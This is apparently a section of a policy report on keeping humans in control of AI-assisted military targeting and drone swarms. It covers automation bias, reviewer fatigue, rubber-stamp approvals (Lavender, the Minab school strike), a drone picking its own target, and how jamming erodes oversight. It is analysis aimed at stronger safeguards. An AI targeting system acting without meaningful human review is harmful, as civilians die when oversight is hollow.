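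The benchmark in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) put three language models in command of a simulated conflict. It counted how often they chose purely civilian targets, choices that appear to violate the rule of distinction. It also counted attacks on infrastructure with both civilian and military uses, which may be lawful but need a careful assessment of proportionality. All three models chose civilian targets in some of the simulations. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are now out of date, so the result is a poor guide to what the best models can do in late 2026.

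The lack of an agreed scale also limits the benchmark. It can record that a model chose to bomb a power station that serves both a city and an army base, but marking that choice right or wrong requires more facts and a judgement about how much weight to give them. Comparing models with experienced officers would be informative, but the officers might disagree among themselves.

People therefore have no proven advantage in accuracy at this judgement, but they can notice an unusual consideration, give reasons and take responsibility for the decision. An operator with 45 seconds for each target cannot do much of this from scratch, so someone has to prepare the estimate of civilian harm beforehand, and the operator has to be able to see when it no longer fits the scene.

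### Whether the strike is worth making

A lawful strike can still be a bad idea. A commander may want to keep a bridge standing because friendly troops need it tomorrow, or leave a radio operator alone because the signals reveal where the headquarters is. Software can consider such reasons only if someone enters them and keeps them up to date. A person often knows the reason behind an order and can work out what it implies when circumstances change.

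Defending against Russian decoy drones takes more than identifying them correctly. Maurin puts their price below $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. If software identifies an incoming object as a decoy with 80% confidence, whether to fire a missile at it still depends on what lies beneath its path, how many missiles are left and what else may be coming. A person has to decide how much risk to accept, even if software can calculate the odds and costs.

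Software already handles part of this work. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven's targeting software can propose and rank the aircraft or weapons for a strike. A user can then compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The United States used the system to help hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war in Iran in 2026, about ten times as many as was possible before. That averages one target every 86 seconds across the whole force.

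Those figures measure output, but they don't show how many of the 1,000 strikes brought the United States closer to its aims, or whether the planners would have chosen better with fewer targets. Software is good at finding an efficient way to carry out a chosen strike, but there is no comparable public evidence that it is good at deciding which strikes are worth making.

### Arkin's case for the machine

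The comparison has to include the worst human behaviour. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued for many years that autonomous weapons could eventually follow the law of war better than human soldiers do. Arkin has called the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable". Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger, exhaustion or revenge, which machines don't feel.

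A robot also has no life to protect. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, which supports Arkin, points out that a robot can hold its fire when in doubt, where a human soldier might have to shoot in self-defence. A commander could accept the loss of a robot to avoid killing someone who turns out to be harmless.

Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that machines could avoid the human mistake of fitting new information into a story one already believes. Harvard's Belfer Center makes the more modest claim that better recognition could reduce misidentification and accidental harm to civilians.

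Arkin's point about self-defence is persuasive for infantry but weaker for drones. Losing a remotely controlled drone does not kill its pilot, so the operator already has much of the freedom to wait that Arkin wants to give to robots. Operators close to the front do face danger, but rarely from the person on their screen. Operators still get angry and exhausted, but replacing them with software to avoid this helps only if the software can detect the facts on which the law depends, such as whether a soldier is surrendering or attacking.

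*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) sets out two of the ways critics develop this objection: machines may miss subtle cues of surrender, injury or civilian status, and some of their features may make them unpredictable. In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow reviews Arkin's debate with his critics and finds the philosophical case against autonomous weapons weaker than critics have sometimes maintained, but still strong enough to support a ban.

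Arkin himself proposes limiting such weapons to high-intensity wars between states and to specialised missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. Some of these settings contain few civilians. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians. In such places software mostly has to recognise objects, the judgement it makes best.

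### Kunduz and Kabul

An American airstrike in Afghanistan shows how human judgement can fail. On 3 October 2015, a gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz and killed 42 people. The crew had orders to hit a building a few hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized. According to the US military's investigation, the crew had taken off early without a full briefing, and a communications failure kept them from receiving updates in flight. After the aircraft moved away to avoid a possible missile, the target's coordinates pointed to an open field, so the crew looked for a building that matched the description and settled on the hospital.

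The error began with poor information but continued after better information was available. When the aircraft returned to its original course, its location system pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept relying on the description. Shortly before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, which had the hospital on a list of protected sites, but nobody noticed the match.

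Ordinary software could have made that check in a fraction of a second, without interpreting images or the law. Kunduz is therefore strong evidence for automatic safeguards, though it gives little reason to let software choose targets.

The strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 is harder to blame on missing data. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and commanders expected another attack. American drones followed a white Toyota for about eight hours before a missile destroyed it. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

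Analysts had been warned about a white Toyota, a very common car in Kabul. They thought its containers held explosives, when they probably held water, and saw ordinary stops as part of a plot. The Air Force's inspector general blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief. The video showed a child near the car about two minutes before the strike, although the inspector general said the child was easy to miss.

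Here the information was poor and the judgement made matters worse. Good recognition software might have spotted the child, which could have saved lives. But it would also have correctly identified the white Toyota, which would have seemed to confirm the mistake. Software can also make errors that resemble confirmation bias. Shaya's network identified the vehicle from its background, and the software in the Pentagon's Swarm Forge trial apparently defaulted to the white Toyotas from its earlier training.

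Arkin's point about people holding on to a false story explains these failures well. It supports having a second person or an independent program look for evidence against a target, especially when the first reviewer has been following it for a long time. His point about emotion does not explain the failures well, because neither investigation mainly blamed anger or the attackers' fear for their own lives.

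In Kabul, a team using several drones watched one car for hours and still misjudged it. A swarm operator would oversee many drones and have perhaps 45 seconds for each target. That would leave less time to build up a false story about the target, but also much less time to check facts such as whether a container holds water.

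## How a supervisor comes to approve strikes without judging them

An operator can personally approve every strike and still miss most of the software's mistakes. Suppose software nominates 100 targets and 10 of them are wrong. A careful reviewer who catches 8 of the mistakes lets 2 wrong targets through, while a hurried reviewer who catches 3 lets 7 through, yet both satisfy a rule that a human must approve every strike.

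Their records also look similar. If both approve all 90 correct nominations, the careful reviewer approves 92 targets and the hurried one 97. One person can manage 56 reviews an hour at 45 seconds each. At that rate, the careful reviewer authorises about one wrong strike an hour and the hurried one about four.

### Hours of watching

Attention to a dull display starts to fade within about half an hour. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth showed this in the 1940s with a test modelled on radar work. For two hours, participants watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and pressed a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about one double step in six during the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

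People also miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants searched crowded pictures for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. If reviewers missed wrong nominations at the same rates, reducing the software's errors from 10 to 1 per 100 nominations would reduce wrong approvals from 1.6 to 0.3, but reviewers would catch 70% of the errors instead of 84%.

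Too little work also harms performance. In a four-hour simulation that Mary Cummings and colleagues published in 2013, a group of uncrewed vehicles needed the operator only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants found it harder to concentrate as the session went on and were distracted for almost half the time. Some of the best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time, but looked back often enough to help when the software needed them. A pilot supervising long-range bombers could face similar conditions on long, empty transits.

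Operators whose attention has drifted may notice the next alert but not know enough about the situation to judge it. They have to work out which drone sent the picture, what its camera showed earlier and whether friendly troops have moved. With 45 seconds for the whole review, they may accept the software's interpretation of the scene because they have not formed their own.

### Accepting the software's answer

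Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. It can lead an operator to act on wrong advice, or to do nothing because the software gave no alert.

Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested the effect of wrong advice while designing controls for a cruise missile that the US Navy could redirect in flight. Sixty-four students each solved two problems on paper. In each problem, a new target had appeared, and they had to choose a missile for it from a grid that showed which missiles could reach it and how long was left to decide. In one problem, symbols on the grid also showed a computer's ranking of the candidate missiles. For half of the students, this ranking was wrong because the computer's calculation could not account for intelligence that the students had.

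The students decided faster with the ranking, but their overall accuracy did not change significantly. Those given a wrong ranking made more mistakes than those given a correct one. They took no longer to decide, so they do not seem to have stopped to consider the conflict between the ranking and the intelligence.

The extra intelligence may have made the problem harder even without bad advice, and each student made only one decision with the ranking. Cummings and Guerlain still changed their design in response to the result. In the next version, software would list every usable missile without recommending any.

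In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a task closer to identifying a target. They recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. In each of ten test rounds they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

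Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Those with moderate experience of AI were the most likely to change it on an AI's advice. The predicted chance rose from 19% for people with the least experience to 29% at the peak, then fell to 22% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge gives people confidence in AI before they have learned its limits.

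It is reasonable for someone who is guessing to take advice, so changing an answer isn't always a sign of bias. In five practice rounds, participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing.

Soldiers might behave differently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people of similar age and education who had taken the same test in the earlier survey. The analysis covered the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough to identify the aircraft. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%, but the advice was right in about half of the rounds counted. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, knowledge of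 AI, age and sex.

This is good evidence that cadets are less prone to automation bias than civilians, but it doesn't show that their training is the reason. The cadets volunteered for the study and took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. A typical session lasted 12 minutes, which is too short to test what happens after a reviewer has seen the software get hundreds of targets right. In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.

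### Rejecting good advice

Operators can also reject correct advice, an error known as algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement. Civilians can therefore die when operators trust a system too little as well as when they trust it too much.

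False alarms encourage operators to distrust the software. An operator who has rejected one white pickup after another that the software wrongly flagged as a target may stop reading its messages closely, including a warning that a target is next to a hospital.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of the rounds they analysed and members of the public did so in 45.1%, which would make distrust far more common than automation bias. These figures are probably much too high. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and AI advice was given in 44% of rounds, so they should have received it about 519 times. The analysis covers 516 rounds, so it seems to include those in which a cadet's first answer already matched the advice. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

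### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot system classified it as a missile that homes in on radars, and the aircraft did not reply to an electronic identification request. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. On 2 April another battery shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile.

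The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with a software error and worsened because of the habit of relying on automatic settings.

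The crews' trust therefore came partly from policy. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the Patriot as a case of bias in an organisation's policies and procedures, alongside the US Navy's use of Aegis. A crew that follows such a policy may approve a wrong target even if its members are not particularly inclined to trust machines.

### Twenty seconds per target

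The best-known allegation of superficial approval concerns Israel's Lavender system. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* reports that intelligence officers admitted spending 20 seconds approving a strike. One source described this role as a "rubber stamp", The Conversation reports. In the magazine's original investigation, published in April 2024, the source said the 20 seconds served mainly to confirm that the target was male.

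The Israeli army rejects this description. It told The Guardian, in a reply quoted by Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied that it was a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers could attack. It also said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post report, think the claim about seconds was probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

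Public evidence doesn't show how long most reviews took. The 20-second figure comes from anonymous officers describing their own practice, while the army's reply describes what analysts are required to do. Both accounts could be accurate, since officers under pressure may not do everything the rules require.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes hurried reviews, if the reports of them are right, to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue. The time available for each review also depends on staffing. One analyst would need about five weeks to spend 20 seconds on each of the roughly 37,000 names that Lavender reportedly produced. Spending an hour on each would take about 230 analysts a month. That many analysts would be expensive, but an army can choose to assign more of them or approve fewer targets.

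### AI-enabled targeting in Iran

American officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets in Iran, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 13,000 targets had been struck after a month, an average of one every three minutes and 20 seconds. This average doesn't measure how long each review took, because many people can review targets at once. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators' time for review was "exceedingly small", but gave no figure.

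On the first day, 28 February 2026, an American strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. O'Connor puts the dead at 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media put the total at 182, according to a CNN report carried by the Californian television station KEYT.

The Minab school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's inquiry. For years, satellite pictures had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground, and some analysts had noticed the changes. But the main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had found outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not published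 the findings.

Accounts differ on how much AI was to blame for the Iran school strike. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that former military officials and others told Semafor in March that people had made the mistakes. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI was at fault. It also said that Claude, Anthropic's language model, helps Maven and other software identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

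These accounts are compatible, since people left an old record uncorrected and a fast process gave them less chance to discover the error. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up such errors if it only copies existing tasks.

A reviewer who checked the nomination against the database would have found that it matched. More time would have helped only if the reviewer had another source to check, such as recent satellite images. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, describes one possible safeguard, an automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps that flags discrepancies for a person to examine.

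### Remedies and their cost in speed

The table gives estimates of what five remedies would require if a reviewer takes 45 seconds per target and works at the 70% utilisation ceiling. The details of each remedy are illustrative.

| Remedy | Assumption | Targets judged per reviewer per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 seconds per target | 56 |
| Cap on approvals | 30 approvals an hour, with 92% of targets approved | 33 |
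| Evidence before recommendation | 15 extra seconds per target | 42 |
| Planted test cases | 1 case in 20 is a test | 53 |
| Second reviewer | Two people judge every target | 28 |
| Rotation | Half an hour of reviewing, then half an hour of other work | 28 |

A cap gives reviewers more time, but someone could still approve 30 targets in the first ten minutes and comply. Adding a minimum period for reviewing the full quota helps. American rules for laboratory staff who screen cell samples for cancer, for example, allow at most 100 slides in 24 hours and require that maximum to be spread over at least eight hours. A lighter load may reduce errors only modestly, however. In the air traffic experiment by Lee and colleagues, people made only slightly fewer errors at low utilisation than at high. Commanders will also be most tempted to lift a cap when many targets appear at once, which is when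 reviewers most need it.

Another option is to show the reviewer the video and map first, and the software's conclusion only after the reviewer has recorded a judgement. Participants in both aircraft surveys worked in this order, and some still changed a right answer to a wrong one. Neither survey tested the opposite order, so they don't measure how much this order helps.

Research on pilots gives some support for leaving out the software's recommendation. Cummings and Guerlain describe a 2001 study of icing in flight by Sarter and Schroeder, in which pilots with a decision aid did better than those without one when its advice was right, and worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder therefore preferred displays that present information without recommending an action, unless the aid is perfectly reliable. But if the software showed a drone operator only scenes in which it had flagged a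 target, the operator would still know that it had classified something in each scene as a target.

Planted test cases would make a flag less informative. Airports already use such tests, with software that inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Wolfe's results suggest that reviewers would catch more wrong nominations if they saw such errors more often. The tests would also show how many each reviewer catches, which approval records do not. With ten tests and a pass mark of six, the careful reviewer in the opening example would fail about 3% of the time, and the hurried one would pass about 5%. If one case in 20 were a test, ten tests would take about three and a half hours.

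The tests have to resemble real mistakes, because a reviewer who reliably rejects pickups outside the permitted area may still fail to recognise a soldier trying to surrender. The system must also prevent any approval of a test case from reaching a weapon.

A second reviewer helps if the two make different mistakes. If each independently caught 3 of every 10 wrong targets, about 5 would get past both, compared with 7 past a single reviewer. But in a flight simulation study that Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, two-person crews were as likely as individuals to follow wrong automated instructions and to miss problems that the automation had not reported. Teaching participants about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but did not reduce the number of unreported problems they missed.

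At Minab, a second reviewer using the same database would probably have approved the school too. A second reviewer needs separate information and should not know the first reviewer's verdict. A force could also reserve the second review for harder cases, such as targets near homes. If these made up a fifth of nominations, each reviewer could still review about 47 targets an hour.

Older research supports shifting work away from tired operators. Mackworth's participants maintained their early performance when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. Rotating operators on a fixed schedule requires no sensors, although workload estimates could help a commander decide when to rotate them early. Operators should hand over a few drones at a time, to another person rather than to software.

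## When the human decision is made and how long it stays valid

Even a careful approval is based on what the operator saw at the time, and the scene can change before the weapon arrives. Deciding late keeps the information current, but it requires an available operator and a working radio link shortly before every strike. Deciding early avoids both requirements but leaves more time for the scene to change.

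*Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* (Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, 2026) takes three terms from Baum and Laux (2026) for the timing of oversight when a system can act without waiting for a person's decision. In *synchronous* oversight, the person watches constantly and can intervene in real time. In *asynchronous* oversight, the person checks from time to time or after an action, so a correction affects only what the system does later. In *anticipatory* oversight, the person sets constraints before the system begins making decisions.

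Asynchronous oversight suits work that a drone can repeat, such as searching a field. It cannot protect anyone at a target a drone has already struck, but a review may lead the commander to tighten the limits for the next mission.

### Four designs

The table compares four ways of placing the human decision.

| Design | What the operator sees | What the operator decides | If the radio link fails | How it breaks |
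|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each engagement | One target and its surroundings | Whether to attack that target | Without approval, the drone cannot attack; after approval, nobody can call it off | Nominations queue up and reviews become hurried |
| One approval for a group | Several targets, perhaps in one picture | Whether to attack all of them | Drones either continue to their approved targets or break off, depending on the design | A civilian vehicle slips through among military ones, or the last strike comes too late |
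| Veto period | A target and a countdown | Whether to stop the attack | No veto can arrive, so the drone must either hold fire or attack unsupervised | The countdown ends while the operator is busy |
| Limits set in advance | A map, intelligence reports and a list of target types | Where, when and what the drones may attack | Drones carry on within the limits | The software picks the wrong object, or civilians move into the area |

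Airbus (2026) describes an in-the-loop system. Its software makes proposals and handles non-critical operations alone, but the operator "must provide the final authorisation" for critical decisions. Of the four designs, approving each engagement gives the most up-to-date decision, provided the operator sees live video. If the screen shows an image saved when the target was nominated, that image becomes older while the nomination waits in the queue. That wait averaged 6 minutes 45 seconds with 12 drones in the earlier queue example.

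An operator who approves several targets together is also in the loop, but only at the moment of approval. When Auterion's operator authorised attacks on three inflatable tanks at once, little could change before the drones struck. If the strikes are minutes apart, the approval works more like anticipatory oversight for the last target, unless the operator keeps watching and can still call the drone off.

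A veto period counts as synchronous oversight only if the operator is watching. The 30-second period that Cummings and Mitchell tested is also short for a proper review. In the earlier queue model, reviews average 45 seconds, and about half last longer than 30. With eight drones and a reviewer who takes every nomination in turn, the countdown would end before the review did for 77% of nominations. A five-minute veto period would reduce that to 7%, but by the end of it a lorry travelling at 50 kilometres an hour could be 4 kilometres away.

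A veto period therefore saves little attention if the operator reviews every target properly. Most of the saving comes from targets that the operator skips or only glances at. In the system's log, these look the same as targets the operator reviewed and agreed to attack, because in both cases the operator did nothing.

Setting limits in advance is anticipatory oversight. It saves operators the most attention because one decision can cover many drones and any number of targets. Some proposed international rules would require limits on area and time. Swarmer's trench missions may also count as anticipatory oversight if the operator gives the command to engage before the scout has found anything.

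### A drone that chose its own target

In January 2026, a small drone at a Swedish test range chose a vehicle and attacked it without a person approving the target. The test drew wider attention in September, when Amir (2026) reported it for TechRadar in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. According to the headline, the drone relied on a map drawn by people.

InternetUA, relaying that article, reports that the drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had defined the mission, set the parameters and pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by but did not intervene. The drone was an ALMA, a cheap loitering munition (a drone that can circle while it looks for a target) made by BAE Systems Bofors. Bofors presented ALMA as a concept that January, according to Nordic Defence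 Sector, a trade publication.

Scaleout Systems supplied the software. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) probably describes the same demonstration, although it names a different aircraft. The software scored each detected object using criteria that people can set for each mission, and sent the drone after the one with the highest score. If an object with a higher score came into view, the drone could switch to it without human approval. If the drone lost sight of its target, it flew to the last known position and kept searching.

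People had therefore decided where the drone could operate and what made a target valuable, but nobody had decided to attack that particular vehicle. It was an engineering vehicle, which is not one of the three target types Scaleout lists (missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles), though it may have been standing in for one of them.

The test is good evidence that a small drone can find, choose and hit a vehicle using only its onboard computer, but weaker evidence that limits set in advance are enough to control one. According to InternetUA, the radio link worked throughout, so the standby pilot could provide synchronous oversight, which jamming would have prevented. Neither account mentions civilian vehicles on the range, so the test doesn't show whether the software would have ranked one as a target.

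Weapons that choose a target within limits have existed for decades. InternetUA gives the example of Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, which can find and attack radars whose positions were unknown at launch. The Harpy detects radar signals, which few civilian objects emit. A weapon that relies on a camera, by contrast, has to distinguish vehicles by their appearance, so a limit on target type is only as reliable as the recognition software.

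### Green, amber and red

Most control software will probably mix these designs, with different rules for different tasks. Stark, a German drone company, has a system called Minerva that lets one operator supervise many aircraft. Sacra's *One Operator For Many Drones*, a note from a firm that researches private companies for investors, describes Minerva's interface as a traffic light. In green mode, the drone flies and carries out its task alone. In amber, a person approves only unusual cases, and in red, a person has full manual control. Sacra sees the scheme as essentially a way to save labor.

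In *Agentic C2 Software for Multi-Domain Operations*, Stark promises to shorten the time between a sensor's detection and a weapon's response, with planning software that supports the operator at every step. Stark took part in German army trials that combined Minerva with its Virtus loitering munition and the Vector reconnaissance drone. It says the aim was to cut the time between detection and engagement, and to give the army a usable system by 2027. A faster sequence also makes the human decision less likely to be out of date when the weapon strikes, as long as the time is saved on data transfer and flight, not on the review itself.

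In describing the colours, Sacra does not specify whether an attack can ever be green. Involving a person only in unusual cases makes sense for a route change, but for an attack, amber would protect civilians only if the software recognised that the case was unusual. The US Air Force program described earlier was about 90% confident but about 25% accurate, so it would have sent few of its mistakes to a person. At Minab, the database listed the school as a military site, and nothing in that record would have turned the light amber.

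It would be safer for people to fix the colours beforehand according to the task and the place. A commander could require approval for every attack near homes, however confident the software is. Software could still move a case towards more human control, for example from green to amber, but never towards less.

### How jamming moves the decision earlier

An operator who approves each engagement needs a radio link up to the moment of approval. If the enemy is jamming the last 2 kilometres of the route, the operator has to approve the target before the drone enters that stretch. At 20 metres a second, the drone then flies for 100 seconds after the operator's last chance to look, compared with 10 seconds in Auterion's tank demonstration. If the jamming covers the last 12 kilometres, the gap grows to 10 minutes. If it reaches the launch site, the operator has to decide before take-off.

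Jamming also changes what the operator can decide. Over a short distance, the operator can still choose a particular vehicle and leave the approach to terminal guidance. But software that locks on from about 1 kilometre, the average that CSIS reported for combat, cannot lock on to a vehicle 12 kilometres away. The operator must then approve a location, or a type of vehicle within an area, and let the software choose the specific target. So jamming can force operators to set limits in advance instead of approving each engagement, even if nobody intended to give the software that choice.

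Designers also have to decide what a drone does when it loses contact with its operator. If it breaks off the attack, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer. If it carries on, jamming won't stop the attack but will prevent the operator from calling it off. A compromise is to let an approval expire after a set time, which could be short near houses and longer at sea.

Scaleout's drone already records when its software last detected the target and can use this to determine whether to continue the pursuit. The expiry time for a human approval should instead run from when a person last looked at the scene, because a drone can keep a lorry in view while a family walks up to it.

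Area limits have a further weakness under jamming, because the drone has to know where it is, and an enemy that jams the radio link may also jam satellite navigation. Saab's *BlueBear successfully demonstrates autonomous containment technology for the RAF* reports progress on keeping autonomous aircraft within safe bounds. But a drone inside its boundary can still detect targets outside it with its camera. In the Swarm Forge trials, the software nominated white pickups outside the permitted area, so it needed a check on the target's position as well as the drone's own.

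### Does a decentralised swarm rule out approval?

Drones can keep coordinating under jamming if they make decisions with their neighbours instead of waiting for a central computer. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, of the German Aerospace Center, rate this decentralised arrangement high for robust communication but low for human involvement. They argue that an operator can't follow the combined behaviour of many such drones in real time, so keeping a person in the loop becomes "virtually impossible" and synchronous oversight impractical. They see asynchronous and anticipatory oversight as the remaining options.

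They prefer central control with spare command posts and a mesh network, in which a message can take several routes. This would help if one relay or post were lost, but less if an enemy jammed the whole area. Their ratings summarise trends in other studies, not results from new trials.

Their argument is convincing for how a swarm moves, but it goes too far when applied to attacks. Drones can divide up a search among themselves and still hold fire until a person approves each target. This requires only occasional messages to and from the operator, not a continuous view of every drone. A force can therefore decentralise flying and keep human approval of each engagement, unless jamming blocks every message.

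Brief contact can also renew an old decision. The pilots of Lasar's Group reconnect to their long-range bombers for a few minutes to line up each strike. UAS Vision's *Shield AI and Destinus Demonstrate Autonomous Strike and Teaming Capabilities* describes a trial in Segovia in which the two companies sent new target information to a drone in flight. Such an update renews the human decision only if a person has looked at the new information. If software finds new coordinates and sends them automatically, the human decision is as old as before.

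### How a decision ages

A simple example shows how quickly an approval can go out of date. Suppose a civilian enters the area around a target once every 20 minutes on average. The chance that at least one has entered since a person last looked is:

chance = 1 − e^(−t / T)

Here t is the time since the last human look, T is the average time between arrivals (20 minutes), and e is about 2.718.

| Time since the last human look | How such a delay could arise | Chance that a civilian has entered |
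|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | The last 200 metres at 20 metres a second | 0.8% |
| 30 seconds | A veto period, if the operator looks only at the start | 2.5% |
| 100 seconds | Jamming over the last 2 kilometres | 8% |
| 10 minutes | Jamming over the last 12 kilometres | 39% |
| 30 minutes | Limits set half an hour in advance | 78% |
| 50 minutes | A long flight with no further contact | 92% |

The last row matches an existing weapon, Stark's Virtus. UNN's *The AFU may receive AI-powered drone swarms* reports that it has a range of up to 100 kilometres, cruises at about 120 kilometres an hour and can carry out tasks without contact with the operator. At that speed, a flight to maximum range takes about 50 minutes.

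When an operator approves several targets at once, the approval is older by the time the later ones are struck. Suppose the operator approves five targets in separate places, and the strikes follow after 10, 40, 70, 100 and 130 seconds. Civilians arrive at each place at the same average rate, which gives a 25% chance that someone enters at least one of the places before its strike. If all five strikes came after 10 seconds, the chance would be 4%.

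The example assumes that the area was empty when the person looked and that they would have noticed anyone there. In Kabul, the team missed a child who appeared in the video about two minutes before the strike, so even a recent look does not guarantee that the area is clear. The example also assumes that people arrive independently and at a steady rate. Real arrivals are less regular, since a road that is empty all morning may fill when a school closes.

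The formula counts everyone who has entered, including people who have since left. If civilians stay for five minutes on average, the chance that at least one is present after 30 minutes is about 22%, not 78%. After 10 seconds it is still 0.8%, because hardly anyone has had time to leave. The 78% figure fits better where people arrive and stay, as they might in a shelter.

Finally, the example assumes that only a person can notice a new arrival. Software on the drone could keep watching for people and cancel the attack if it saw any. If it detected 80% of arrivals, the chance that someone would arrive undetected within 30 minutes would fall from 78% to 26%. The software would not need a radio link, and a false alarm would waste an attack and perhaps a drone rather than kill a civilian. The case for letting software cancel an attack that a person has approved is therefore stronger than the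 case for letting it start one.

### Sea, sky and towns

Deciding early can free much of an operator's attention. If twenty drones raise 120 targeting decisions an hour and each takes 45 seconds to review, they would take up 150% of one reviewer's time. If the targets came in groups of five that shared a scene, and each group took 125 seconds, they would take up 83%. An operator who spent ten minutes of every half-hour setting limits would use only 33%, but some attacks would then rest on information half an hour old.

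Whether a delay between the human decision and the strike is acceptable depends mainly on how often civilians appear. By this measure, a half-hour-old decision at sea can be safer than a ten-second-old one in a town. If a civilian vessel or aircraft enters a stretch of open sea once every ten hours on average, the chance that one has arrived after 30 minutes is only about 5%. If a civilian enters a street once a minute on average, the chance is about 15% after just 10 seconds.

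Warships are also easier to recognise than fighters in a town, and the ICRC reports that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against them. But a warship at 30 knots can travel 28 kilometres in half an hour, so a limit set that far in advance has to cover a large area, which may include fishing boats and merchant ships. The risk to civilian vessels is lower in remote waters that civilian traffic avoids than in a busy strait.

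The case for advance limits is strongest for intercepting incoming drones. These carry no crew, they may be about to kill someone, and the defender may have only seconds to respond. Chomsky's *Fortem conducts autonomous counter-drone swarm test using AI-powered SkyDome system* reports a test in which a single control system directed five interceptors that captured five incoming drones. The company, Fortem Technologies, reported no collateral damage. Capturing a drone also avoids scattering wreckage below, which matters when the drone is heading for a town.

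Interceptors are fast, so even a decision made at launch is still fairly recent when they reach their targets. Quwa, a defence news outlet, gives the top speed of the Swedish Kreuger 100XR as 354 kilometres an hour. At that speed it would cover 5 kilometres in about 51 seconds.

Defensive use can still be dangerous. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 were defending against missiles. A limit on target type should therefore exclude anything that could have people on board, for example by restricting interceptors to objects too small to carry a person. Commanders can also close a section of airspace to friendly aircraft, or send interceptors only where air traffic controllers know of no other flights.

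None of these advantages holds in towns. Civilians arrive all the time, fighters and civilians may look alike from above, and a vehicle's type doesn't show who is inside. A commander could still set narrow limits, such as one street for the next two minutes, but someone would have to check the street first and keep watching it, which would take about as much attention as approving each strike.

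## What military policy and international law require of the operator

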